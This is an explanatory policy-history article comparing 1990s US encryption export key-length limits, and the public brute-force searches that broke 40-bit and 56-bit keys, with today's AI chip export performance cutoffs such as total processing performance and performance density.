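# Cryptography export key-length limits of the 1990s as a precedent for AI chip performance cutoffs

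## What key-length limits and chip performance cutoffs are

A key-length limit is a rule that treats encryption products differently depending on the number of secret bits in their keys. During the 1990s the United States used these limits to control which encryption products American companies could sell abroad. From 1992 a company could get quick approval to export software with keys of up to 40 bits, while software with longer keys generally needed an individual licence. The government later raised the limit to 56 bits, and in January 2000 it stopped using key length as a main test.

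Similarly, a chip performance cutoff is a numerical level of performance above which a rule applies. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has used cutoffs to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) chips need a licence for export to China and certain other destinations. Congress is now considering a cutoff to decide which chips must carry a tracking feature. In both the 1990s and the 2020s, officials used one measurable property of a largely civilian product as a stand-in for its military importance.

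### Keys and the cost of searching for them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a symmetric system, the sender and the recipient share one key, a string of ones and zeros. Public-key systems use a linked pair of keys, and the owner can publish one of them. Most products combine the two. Symmetric ciphers encrypt the data, and public-key systems manage the keys that the symmetric ciphers need (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*). The 40-bit and 56-bit figures refer to symmetric keys. Public keys have to be much longer to give the same protection. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) equates a 64-bit symmetric key with a public key of roughly 650 bits.

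An eavesdropper who can find no flaw in a cipher can still try every possible key until one decrypts the message. This is called brute-force search, and the number of trials it takes is the work factor. Each bit can be a one or a zero, so a key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values, and each added bit doubles that number. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is sixteen bits longer, so it has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many.

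Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 an ordinary personal computer needed about a month to break a 40-bit key by the crudest methods.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the same 1992 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about a month |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | about 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 2.6 × 10^25 years |

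On average the searcher finds the key halfway through the list, which halves every time in the table and leaves the ratios alone.

The search can be split among many computers, each testing its own share of the keys, so 65,536 of those 1992 computers would get through every 56-bit key in a month. Each doubling of computer speed also offsets one bit of key length. A limit set at a fixed number of bits therefore allows less protection every year as computers get faster.

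Extra key bits make a product much more secure and add almost nothing to the maker's costs. Diffie and Landau observe that very strong systems seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak ones. Companies therefore weakened products to 40 bits to meet the export limit, not to save money. The result is usually called export-grade encryption.

Key length also sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength. If the cipher has a design flaw, an attacker may find a shortcut that needs far fewer trials than the key length suggests. Diffie and Landau state that their arithmetic assumes a properly designed algorithm.

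### Munitions and dual-use items

American export law sorted controlled goods into two classes, and the class could matter as much to a seller as the number of bits in a key. The first class is munitions, meaning arms and related items. The State Department decides which items count as munitions, and on cryptography it took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. The second class is dual-use items, which are civilian goods that also have military uses, such as vehicles, aircraft or copying machines. The Commerce Department controls their export.

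After the Second World War armies and governments bought nearly all the encryption equipment there was, and the government placed all cryptography among the munitions, whatever its purpose. It stayed there, in Diffie and Landau's view, long after most observers thought this reasonable. (The two wrote from Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules, and they argue openly for them. Their description of the licensing machinery does not depend on that argument.)

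A company exporting a munition needed an individual licence that specified the product and the actual customer. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business allowed for buying even a major computer system. Naming the customer was also difficult because much software was sold through resellers, who might not know the final buyers or might not want to share their names with a supplier. The law on military exports made no allowance for foreign availability, meaning the existence of comparable products from suppliers outside US control. The State Department could therefore block a sale it judged militarily unwise even when the customer would buy the same thing elsewhere.

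Commerce, by contrast, controlled dual-use goods mostly by broad product category and country of destination, and it weighed military risk against foreign availability. Since the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, a transfer from State to Commerce could decide whether a product with encryption was worth making. State could transfer individual products through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction, and the 1992 agreement behind the 40-bit limit expedited that procedure for some software.

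On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption as a class by executive order (*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, 1996). In a memorandum the same day, he gave as reasons for the new policy the growing use of encryption to protect privacy outside the military and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy (Clinton, 1996).

The move from State to Commerce helped sellers less than it appeared to. The order allowed the Secretary of Commerce to consider foreign availability but did not require him to act on it, which removed much of the advantage of dual-use status. When Commerce took over the products that December, its interim rule in the Federal Register (1996) imposed new national security and foreign policy controls on them. The licensing staff also moved from State, and Diffie and Landau report a feeling at the time that the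 form had changed more than the substance.

AI chips fall under the dual-use regime, which is run by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, known in the 1990s as the Bureau of Export Administration. Here too, an item's class is a poor guide to how much paperwork its exporter faces. For sales of certain chips to China, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to list intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. Encryption exporters faced a similar demand to identify users in 1990. The chip exporter must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site and have an independent American laboratory check at least a sample of each shipment.

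### How the chip rules count speed

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. AI models run on matrix multiplication, whose basic step, the multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *A Guide to AI TOPS and NPU Performance Metrics*, an industry explainer, describes this step as the core of AI workloads and gives TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, as the usual measure of chip performance.

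TOPS alone can be misleading because a chip can often do more operations per second on shorter numbers, which are less precise. The official measure, total processing performance (TPP), corrects for this by multiplying the rate by the numbers' length in bits. (Bits here measure precision, not secrecy.) In the worked example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

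Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The formal definition contains an extra factor of two because it starts from multiply-accumulates and counts each as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' datasheets normally count the same way, so the published rate can be used without doubling it.

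Several details of the definition leave less room to dispute a chip's TPP. If a chip works at more than one bit length, the bureau uses the one that gives the highest TPP. It adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip. Some chips can process matrices with many zeros faster, and their makers advertise that higher speed, but the bureau uses the rate for dense matrices.

TPP is a theoretical peak, which the bureau takes from the highest figure the manufacturer claims. Real performance can fall well short. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the export controls, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, although the two chips have fairly similar specifications. Like key length, TPP is easy to state and check, and it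 marks the best a product could do if everything else about it were well made.

Two slow chips working together can do much of the job of one fast chip, whereas encrypting a second message with a 40-bit key does nothing to strengthen the first. Developers train the largest AI models on enormous numbers of chips at once, so a cutoff on TPP alone leaves an obvious way around it. When the government revised the chip rules in October 2023, Export Compliance Daily reported the bureau's concern that companies would buy more of the smaller chips and combine them to match the restricted ones.

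The bureau responded with a further measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimetres. (The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits.) Suppose a designer splits an 800-square-millimetre die with a TPP of 4,800 into two 400-square-millimetre dies with a TPP of 2,400 each. The performance density of each smaller die is still 6, the same as the original, so a rule based on density can still catch the smaller chips. The bureau counts only the area of logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern manufacturing processes, so a maker cannot lower the figure by adding memory or silicon with older, planar transistors.

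The line also depends on a chip's intended market. The bureau exempts chips below a TPP of 4,800 if they are not designed or marketed for data centres, and the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the 2023 revision released certain high-end gaming chips in this way. Officials in the 1990s had the same difficulty telling civilian from military products. Diffie and Landau liken the officials' first approach to sorting guns by calibre, where small arms have civilian uses and artillery does not. The approach worked badly for cryptography, because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

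### Permission to sell and the duty to add a feature

The United States has used numerical limits to decide what companies may sell abroad, including the 40-bit limit on encryption keys and, since 2022, chip performance cutoffs. These limits can also determine how strictly officials review an export application. For instance, the January 2026 chip rule uses limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth to determine which applications for China officials will consider case by case and which they will presume to refuse.

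A cutoff can also set what a product must contain. The proposed Chip Security Act would use one to determine which chips need location verification. This is a governance feature, meaning a function built into a chip or its software that lets someone check or enforce a rule.

The encryption regime used key length both to limit exports and to determine which sellers had to promise the government a feature. For 1997 and 1998, the government let manufacturers export products using the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, its own cipher for unclassified information, fairly freely. In return, they had to sign memoranda promising to develop systems with key recovery, a feature that lets an authorised third party, such as a government, obtain the key. This was looser than a direct mandate, because the feature was due in later products and companies that declined could keep selling at 40 bits. But the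 obligation still depended on key length, so the episode is relevant to a tracking requirement as well as to export cutoffs. The government dropped the condition in September 1998, when it eased exports of 56-bit products generally.

Some effects of these rules came from having a numerical limit and plainly did not depend on encryption being software. A company that may sell anything up to a certain number has a reason to design a product that falls just short of it, and a fixed limit becomes outdated as technology improves, whatever it measures. Other effects seem to depend on people being able to copy a program for free and publish it anywhere. Diffie and Landau partly credit the end of the limits to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. The policy rested on the assumption that software came as a finished package from an identifiable manufacturer, but loose groups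 of volunteers around the world were writing open-source programs.

An H200 chip can't be downloaded as encryption software can, although a customer abroad can rent time on one over a network. Where it is unclear whether an outcome of the key-length limits depended on encryption being software, the computer export limits of the 1990s offer a comparison. The United States limited the speed of the computers that American firms could export, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Computers are physical goods, so if the same outcome occurred under those limits, it cannot be explained simply by encryption being software.

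## The 40-bit limit of 1992 and the searches that broke 40-bit and 56-bit keys

The 40-bit limit came out of a dispute over which department should license ordinary retail software. In November 1990 President Bush ordered officials to take dual-use items off the munitions list unless doing so would endanger significant national security interests. One candidate was mass-market encryption software, which anyone could buy in a shop or by mail and install without much help. *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes what followed. In April 1991 the State and Defense departments agreed to keep this software on the list so that the NSA could go on reviewing every new product. In January 1992 State reversed itself and proposed handing the software to Commerce, because it thought products already sold so widely were impossible to control. Defense refused,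 saying Commerce's controls were inadequate, and the NSA successfully appealed to an under secretary of state.

In Congress, Representative Mel Levine of California had introduced a bill to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program. According to *Code Words*, a report in Reason magazine later that year, the NSA agreed to a compromise after the bill appeared. The agency negotiated with the Software Publishers Association (SPA), a trade group that estimated American companies could be selling $3 billion to $6 billion of encryption software abroad each year by 1997.

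The talks seem to have nearly failed. In June 1992, John Gilmore told an email security list that the talks had fallen through at about the time they became public (*Re: PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement*, 1992). The agreement still came within weeks, and Reason dates it to July 17.

### What the agreement allowed

State amended its regulations that month to create a fast review for mass-market software. Once a product passed, it moved to Commerce's list, and its maker no longer needed a munitions licence for each customer. To qualify, the product had to use one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a key of no more than 40 bits. RC2 encrypts data in fixed blocks, and RC4 encrypts it as a continuous stream. Both belonged to RSA Data Security, a California company that kept their designs secret. If the product also used the company's public-key system, that system's keys could be up to 512 bits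 long.

The review took seven or fifteen days. In one request for the fifteen-day review, the applicant sent the same papers to the State Department and the NSA, explaining why the product counted as mass-market software, which ciphers it contained, where those ciphers came from, and whether the product was designed to a military specification (Karn, 1994, *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for "Applied Cryptography", a book by Bruce Schneier*).

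The agreement did not cover the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which companies could generally export for secrecy only to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American firms. The agreement provided for twice-yearly meetings at which a representative of the National Security Council would hear the software industry's concerns, including whether the key-length limit should rise as computers became more powerful.

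Accounts differ on who made this agreement. Reason names the Bush administration and the SPA. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, a news report of September 1992, names the NSA and the SPA, while Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, names the State Department and the SPA. Diffie and Landau, writing years later, describe a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security. The best evidence on the industry side is probably RSA Data Security's own press release, *BSAFE 2.0 Announced* (1992), which attributes the "fast track" to the SPA's urging even though the company had reason to claim the credit itself. So the SPA most likely did the bargaining, while RSA Data Security supplied the ciphers. By September 1 the company was selling a toolkit that let software makers put the approved ciphers into a single worldwide version of a program.

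### Objections in 1992

Critics attacked both the 40-bit limit and the choice of ciphers. Dave Banisar of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility told Garfinkel that 40-bit products would promote a false sense of security. Eugene Spafford, a computer security specialist at Purdue University, inferred from the NSA's preference for a secret, proprietary cipher that the agency either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or knew how to break this kind of cipher. Gilmore, criticising the draft, similarly complained that public cryptographers had never examined the two ciphers, and he wondered whether RSA Data Security had done the NSA some favour in return.

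Gilmore also noticed that the draft required each message to carry its initialization vector in readable form. This is a starting value that makes identical messages encrypt differently. Gilmore guessed that secret, random vectors would defeat the NSA's large-scale decryption hardware. The later public searches didn't settle whether the NSA had a shortcut into RC2 or RC4, but they made the question less important by showing that 40-bit keys could be broken without one.

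Jim Bidzos, president of RSA Data Security, which sold the approved ciphers, estimated that a computer running 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. He thought the most likely attackers were engineers using their employers' machines at night without permission. Avadis Tevanian, who ran system software at the computer maker NeXT, concluded from the same figure that a few hundred of his company's workstations could break one in a day.

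The NSA disputed that export rules did much harm. In a statement that Schneier reprints, it said it consistently approved more than 90 percent of the cryptologic products that the State Department referred to it for export licences. This figure excludes products that companies never submitted. GAO found that the detailed criteria were generally classified, and that the NSA advised companies on whether a planned product would be exportable. A company told at that stage that its product would not be exportable had little reason to apply for a licence.

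### Why 40 bits suited neither side

A 40-bit key was too short for businesses. Diffie and Landau point out that product plans and personnel records have to stay secret for years, far longer than a 40-bit key could be trusted to protect them.

Diffie and Landau argue that the NSA was not content with the 40-bit limit, even though it could read any message it chose, because it first had to choose which messages to read. An eavesdropping agency intercepts enormous amounts of traffic and has a fraction of a second to determine whether each message is worth recording. It can't select encrypted messages by their content. While encryption is rare, the agency can record every encrypted message and treat the encryption as a sign that the message is interesting. Once encryption is common, recording all of it fills the agency's disks. In their view, 40-bit encryption on even a few percent of the world's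 communications would have been a formidable barrier.

How much 40-bit encryption hindered the NSA depends on how fast the agency could search for keys, which is secret. Sorting traffic by content is hopeless if finding each key takes a minute, but it may be feasible at a central site if each takes a fraction of a millisecond. According to the 1996 estimates described below, a $300 million machine could search that fast. By then the prospect of longer keys in equally common products was probably a bigger problem for the NSA than 40-bit messages. At 56 bits the same machine would need about 12 seconds for each message, which is fast enough to read a chosen target's mail but far too slow to sort traffic.

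### Breaking 40-bit keys, 1995 to 1997

The first well-known public test of the 40-bit limit came in July 1995, when Hal Finney, a member of the cypherpunks mailing list, recorded an encrypted session with Netscape's order server and challenged others to read it. Netscape, the leading maker of Web browsers, protected online purchases with a protocol called SSL, and the version it could export kept only 40 bits of each key secret.

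Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, announced the answer in August. *SSL message broken* (Doligez 1995) describes how he wrote a "quick-and-dirty" search program and ran it on almost every machine he could use at three French institutions, about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Most of the machines' owners were on holiday. Together the machines tried an average of 850,000 keys a second and found the right one after eight days, having covered a little more than half of the possible keys.

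Finney's reply, *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995), confirmed the result and added that a separate effort coordinated by Adam Back had found the key at about the same time. Eric Young, a participant in that effort, had started at the midpoint of the range and worked upwards, and the key lay about one percent below his starting point.

Doligez understood the export limit as an attempt to make encryption easy for governments to break but too hard for amateurs. "It fails on the second count," he wrote. In the British press, Arthur's *Net's pounds 30bn secret is revealed* described the break as a threat to online business, which forecasters expected to reach £30 billion.

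Doligez's machine list also casts doubt on Diffie and Landau's estimate that one personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Three years later, the fastest single-processor workstations in his network tried 33,000 keys a second, so one of them would have needed more than a year to try every key. The estimate of a month is therefore probably too short by a factor of ten or more, and Bidzos's estimate of a year looks closer. The error doesn't affect the ratios between key lengths, and it mattered little in practice because people who wanted to break a key did not limit themselves to one computer.

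Later attempts were quicker. Finney set a second challenge that August, and about 200 people working together over the internet solved it in just under 32 hours, according to *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, a survey by the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton. In January 1996 Andrew Twyman, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke a 40-bit session in under eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer's maker put the cost at $584 a session, while Netscape had said that breaking one would take at least $10,000 of computing time.

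On January 28, 1997, RSA Data Security opened a public contest offering cash prizes for decrypting messages encrypted with keys of different lengths. By then, the company had a commercial interest in showing that short keys were weak. Goldberg, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, decrypted the 40-bit message in three and a half hours. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) reports that he used about 250 idle workstations at the university to test 100 billion keys an hour. The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." A group under Germano Caronni in Zurich found the same key a few minutes later.

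Goldberg was somewhat lucky. In three and a half hours he had time to try only about a third of the 1.1 trillion possible keys, and an average search at his speed would have taken five and a half hours. Even so, his 250 machines together were about thirty times as fast as the 120 Doligez used in 1995.

### The 1996 estimates of what a search costs

Between the two 40-bit breaks, seven specialists met for one day in Chicago in November 1995 to work out how long keys should be. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) records that the Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, hired them. The industry wanted looser export rules, so the sponsor had an interest in the answer. But the seven were about as well qualified as anyone outside government. Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, and Michael Wiener had published a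 detailed design for a machine to break DES. Ronald Rivest, who had created RC4, one of the two ciphers in the 1992 agreement, endorsed the conclusion that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection".

Blaze and colleagues started from the attacker's budget and considered three kinds of equipment. Ordinary computers cost nothing to someone who can borrow them, but they test keys inefficiently. A $200 field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that the buyer can configure for a particular task, could test 30 million DES keys a second, about a thousand times as many as a personal computer. A $10 application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip made for a single task, could test 200 million keys a second, but only a buyer who could pay for the design and order in quantity would get that price.

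| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | Time for a 40-bit key | Time for a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | almost nothing | borrowed computer time | 1 week | infeasible | 45 |
| Casual hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGA | 12 minutes | 18 months | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGA | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 |
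| Corporate department | $300,000 | ASIC | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | FPGA | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 |
| Big company | $10 million | ASIC | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | ASIC | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

The times are averages. Blaze and colleagues also calculated a cost per key by spreading the price of the equipment over three years of continuous use. Recovering a 40-bit key cost eight cents with FPGAs, and recovering a 56-bit key cost $5,000 with FPGAs or $38 with custom chips.

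"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. A $10 million machine would take six years to find a key of that length. A $300 million machine would take 70 days, or about five keys a year. Each key would cost about $19 million, more than all but a few secrets are worth.

They recommended at least 90 bits for new systems. They wanted keys that would still be safe in 20 years, because people use a cipher for decades and some of the secrets it protects last as long. They assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, and each doubling requires one more bit to keep a key equally safe. There are a little over 13 doublings in 20 years, so they added 14 bits to the 75 and rounded up to 90. The government's own recent design for protecting telephone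 calls used 80-bit keys, between their two figures.

Some of the estimates were too favourable to the attacker. Ian Goldberg and David Wagner tested the ciphers on real FPGAs and concluded that the report had overrated the chips. They estimated that breaking one DES key a year would take $45,000 in chips, compared with about $15,000 implied by the report's figures. The 40-bit column is even less reliable because it uses DES speeds, and RC4 takes longer to set up each new key. The report acknowledged that this extra time might be worth as much as eight extra bits, and Goldberg and Wagner found that ordinary software was better than FPGAs for attacking RC4. Only the estimate for borrowed computers has direct evidence behind it, since the report's figure of a week is close to Doligez's eight days.

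These errors hardly affect the recommendations. If an attacker's equipment costs three times the report's figure, the defender can use a key about one and a half bits shorter. Clayton agrees, and puts the difference at a couple of bits.

### Breaking 56-bit keys, 1997 to 1999

The evening Goldberg announced his result, another member of the mailing list, Stewart (1997), wrote in *Re: RC5-12/32/5 contest solved* that he expected officials to point out that a 56-bit key takes 65,000 times as long as a 40-bit key, which would be 26 years "for a whole building full of computers". The arithmetic is correct, since three and a half hours multiplied by 65,536 is about 26 years. Commerce had just begun to allow 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop key recovery, so the strength of 56-bit keys mattered to export policy at the time.

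The contest's 48-bit message was broken first. Caronni's group found its key on February 10, after 13 days. *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key*, a press release forwarded by Farber (1997), reports 3,500 computers testing 1.5 trillion keys an hour.

DESCHALL, a volunteer project, found the key to the DES message in June after a search of about 90 days. It gave out ranges of keys over the internet to anyone willing to run its program, and 14,000 machines took part on the busiest day. The table in the 1996 report had listed a 56-bit search with borrowed computers as infeasible. That estimate assumed one hacker borrowing time on one network, and the table did not cover a search by thousands of unpaid volunteers using their own machines.

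*Project RC5* reports that another volunteer group, distributed.net, found the contest's other 56-bit key, for the RC5 cipher, in October after 250 days. The group then won the next DES contest, in early 1998, in 39 days.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the export controls, instead spent about $250,000 on a machine built solely to search for DES keys. In July 1998 it found a key in 56 hours, testing nearly 89 billion keys a second. The EFF also published the full design as a book. Diffie and Martin Hellman had sketched a $20 million machine in 1977 that would find one key a day, and a $1 million machine that Wiener designed in 1993 would have found one in three and a half hours. Clayton describes the EFF's machine as the first that anyone admitted to building, and notes a common belief that major governments had been running such machines for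 years.

In January 1999 the EFF and distributed.net together found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, within the 24-hour limit for the full prize.

Luck affects all of these times, because a searcher may find the key early or late. To remove its effect, the last column of the table below gives the time each group would have needed to try every possible key at the average speed Clayton reports.

| Challenge set | Key | Searchers | Time to find the key | Share of keys tried | Time to try every key |
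|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | Doligez, about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | just over half | 15 days |
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% | 2.8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | Goldberg, about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | about a third | 11 hours |
| January 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | Caronni's group, up to 5,000 machines at once | 13 days | 58% | 23 days |
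| January 1997 | 56-bit DES | DESCHALL, up to 14,000 machines in a day | about 90 days | 52% | 174 days |
| January 1998 | 56-bit DES | distributed.net | 39 days | 88% | 44 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | EFF machine | 56 hours | 25% | 9.4 days |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | EFF machine and distributed.net | 22 hours | 22% | 4.2 days |

The two fastest DES results owed a good deal to luck. An average search on the EFF's machine would have taken nearly five days. The 1996 report had estimated three hours for custom chips at a similar price, so the machine was about thirty times slower than predicted. Part of the gap may come from the cost of designing a machine and building only one. A thirtyfold difference in speed corresponds to only about five bits of key length, because each added bit doubles the search time.

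The EFF showed that a small organisation could afford to read messages encrypted with 56-bit keys, two months before the government relaxed export controls on 56-bit products generally. At the speed of the EFF's machine, trying every 40-bit key would take 12 seconds. A 56-bit key still gave more protection than a 40-bit key against some attackers, since a thief who wanted one credit card number would not have built a $250,000 machine to get it.

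Eight more bits still made a key much harder to find. After finding a 56-bit key, Distributed.net began searching for a 64-bit RC5 key and found it in July 2002, 1,757 days later.

### How long sixteen extra bits last

Suppose the cost of a search halves every 18 months. At one bit per halving, *n* extra bits last

*n* × 1.5 years.

On this assumption, the 16 bits between 40 and 56 add 24 years of protection. An official in 1996 could have correctly said, on the same assumption, that it would take until 2020 for a 56-bit key to become as weak as a 40-bit key already was.

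A 56-bit key protects a secret for much less than 24 years. After 24 years, breaking it would cost only what breaking a 40-bit key cost at the start, which was eight cents in late 1995. The key stops protecting a secret as soon as a search costs less than the secret is worth to the attacker.

In late 1995, breaking a 56-bit key with FPGAs cost $5,000. For a secret worth $1,000, the key was strong enough until that cost fell by a factor of five, which takes a little over two halvings, or about three and a half years. Breaking a 40-bit key cost eight cents, more than 13 halvings below $1,000, so that key was already about 20 years short of what the secret needed. Most of the time gained by moving from 40 to 56 bits therefore went to making up that shortfall.

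| | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to break with FPGAs, late 1995 | $0.08 | $5,000 |
| When the cost passes $1,000 | about 20 years earlier | about 3.5 years later |

The prediction puts the crossing in the first half of 1999. As a rough check, the EFF's $250,000 machine was running slightly earlier, by July 1998. Each key costs about $1,100 if one spreads the machine's price over three years of continuous use, as the 1996 report did with its own equipment.

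For an attacker with custom chips at the report's price of $38 a key, the 56-bit key was already too weak for this secret in 1995, by about seven years. A second weakness of the 24-year figure is therefore its assumption that attackers keep using the same kind of equipment while the price per key falls steadily. By the report's estimates, switching from FPGAs to custom chips cuts the cost of a 56-bit key by a factor of about 130, which is seven halvings, or more than ten years of progress. Volunteers changed the price even more abruptly, because they charged nothing. Between the DESCHALL search of 1997 and the joint search of January 1999, the average speed rose about 41 times in 22 months, while doubling every 18 months would have raised it a little more than twice.

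The twice-yearly meetings could have achieved little by raising the limit in step with computers. By the same calculation, computing speed doubled three times in the four and a half years from July 1992 to the end of 1996, which would have raised the limit to 43 bits. Goldberg's workstations could have tried every 43-bit key in under four days.

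## Web browsers: the export edition, the locked strong edition and the patch

Netscape and Microsoft each offered two editions of their Web browsers. The domestic edition, for the United States and Canada, could encrypt with 128-bit keys, while the export edition stayed within the 40-bit limit. The export edition was a below-the-line product, meaning one designed to fall just under a regulatory limit. In 1997 Netscape added the 128-bit mode to its export edition but locked it to work only with approved banks, and Microsoft soon did the same. A free program from Australia then removed the lock from Netscape's browser.

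### Making a strong cipher weak

At the start of a secure Web session under SSL 3.0, the browser and server exchange random numbers that anyone on the line can read. The browser then makes up a secret value, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it to the server. Both sides calculate the session's symmetric key from the secret value and the random numbers. This outline follows *The Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) Protocol Version 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 2011), which was published as a historical record.

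In the strong mode, all 128 bits of the key are secret. In the export mode, both sides keep only 40 bits of what they have calculated and mix them with the public random numbers to make a 128-bit key. The RC4 cipher still runs with a full-length key, but an eavesdropper has to guess only the 40 secret bits. Mozilla, the open-source project that grew out of Netscape, describes the result in a worked example as "RC4 with a 128-bit key, derived from 40 secret bits". Doligez broke an earlier version of this mode in 1995.

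Mixing in the random numbers gave users some protection. With a bare 40-bit key, an attacker could have encrypted a standard opening phrase once under every possible key, stored the results in a table and looked up every later session there. Because the random numbers changed with each session, the attacker had to repeat the search every time.

The export mode also limited the public key that protected the secret value to 512 bits. A server with a longer key had to make a temporary 512-bit key and sign it with the longer one. *56-bit Export TLS* (Banes, 1999), a draft standard for the later 56-bit modes, raises the temporary key to 1,024 bits and notes that servers often kept a temporary key of each size. A 512-bit public key took more work to break than a 40-bit symmetric key, but a server could use the same temporary key for many visitors, and anyone who broke it could read all their sessions.

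In 1992, IBM had found another way to weaken a strong cipher. Its Commercial Data Masking Facility (CDMF) reduced DES's 56-bit key to 40 effective bits. A DES key occupies 64 bits, but the cipher ignores eight of them. CDMF first scrambles the key using DES with a fixed, publicly known key. It then sets 24 of the 64 bits to zero (the eight that DES ignores and sixteen others), which leaves 40. Finally, it encrypts the result under a second fixed key and uses the output as the working DES key.

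On average, 65,536 original keys produce the same working key, so an attacker has only 2^40 working keys to try. The final encryption makes a working key look like any other DES key, but it adds little security, because the attacker can perform the same step on every guess.

Both methods weakened a strong product by adding a step. The export browser did slightly more work than the domestic browser to set up a key and then ran the same RC4 cipher. Netscape didn't need a second, weaker cipher for foreign customers, but every copy it sent abroad contained the strong cipher.

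### Why most Americans ran the export edition

American law did not limit the encryption that people could use within the United States, but most browsers there were export editions. In March 1999 VeriSign, which sold the certificates that Web sites use to prove their identity, put the share at more than 75 percent in the United States and virtually 100 percent abroad, according to American Banker's *Verisign gets go ahead on ID certificate sales*. VeriSign was promoting a certificate whose only advantage was its effect on export browsers, so it had a reason to give a high figure.

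The National Research Council, which had less at stake, had described the same pattern three years earlier in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested. The study found that far more Americans used the export edition of Netscape than the strong one. Netscape gave the export edition away over the internet and sold the strong edition in a box. The free browser had to meet the export limit because anyone abroad could download it.

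In July 1996 Netscape began to offer the strong edition for download to users who filled in a form. Weinstein (1996), a Netscape employee, explained the form to a mailing list in *Netscape download requirements*. The company had to collect each person's name, postal address, email address and telephone number, and keep them in case law enforcement wanted them for an investigation. It had agreed to this to get temporary permission from the State Department. Users who objected could run the export edition or buy the boxed edition.

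The department had asked less of other distributors. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which distributed an email encryption program called PGP, only required people to agree to obey the export laws. In a 1994 letter quoted by the National Research Council, the department seemed willing to let a site offer strong encryption software if the site changed the file's name every few minutes and posted the current name beside a notice limiting use to the United States and Canada.

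Netscape's server checked at least some of the answers. Peter Junger gave a Cleveland address but typed New York's area code by mistake, and the server refused him. A reply to Junger, *address verification databases* (1996), noted that foreign file servers already carried the strong edition and suggested he get his copy there next time. The form therefore did little to stop foreigners who knew where to look, even though it made the strong browser harder to get for Americans who followed the rules.

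Americans had other legal ways to get a strong browser. In August, Microsoft (1996) put a free 128-bit version of Internet Explorer 3.0 on its Web site. In October, Robichaux (1996), in *Netscape does the right thing*, recommended a $49 book about Netscape because its CD held the strong edition. The book's back cover had a small yellow tag reading "NOT FOR EXPORT". By the end of 1996, Americans could easily get 128-bit encryption, but they had to choose it over the export edition, which was easier to get.

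Many other companies offered no strong edition. The National Research Council found that writing a second version with a different key length cost relatively little, but that marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining two products cost more. A program that ran on 50 kinds of computer would have needed 100 versions. Since companies also depended on foreign sales, it was often cheapest to sell a single product that met the export limit. Microsoft, for example, shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not.

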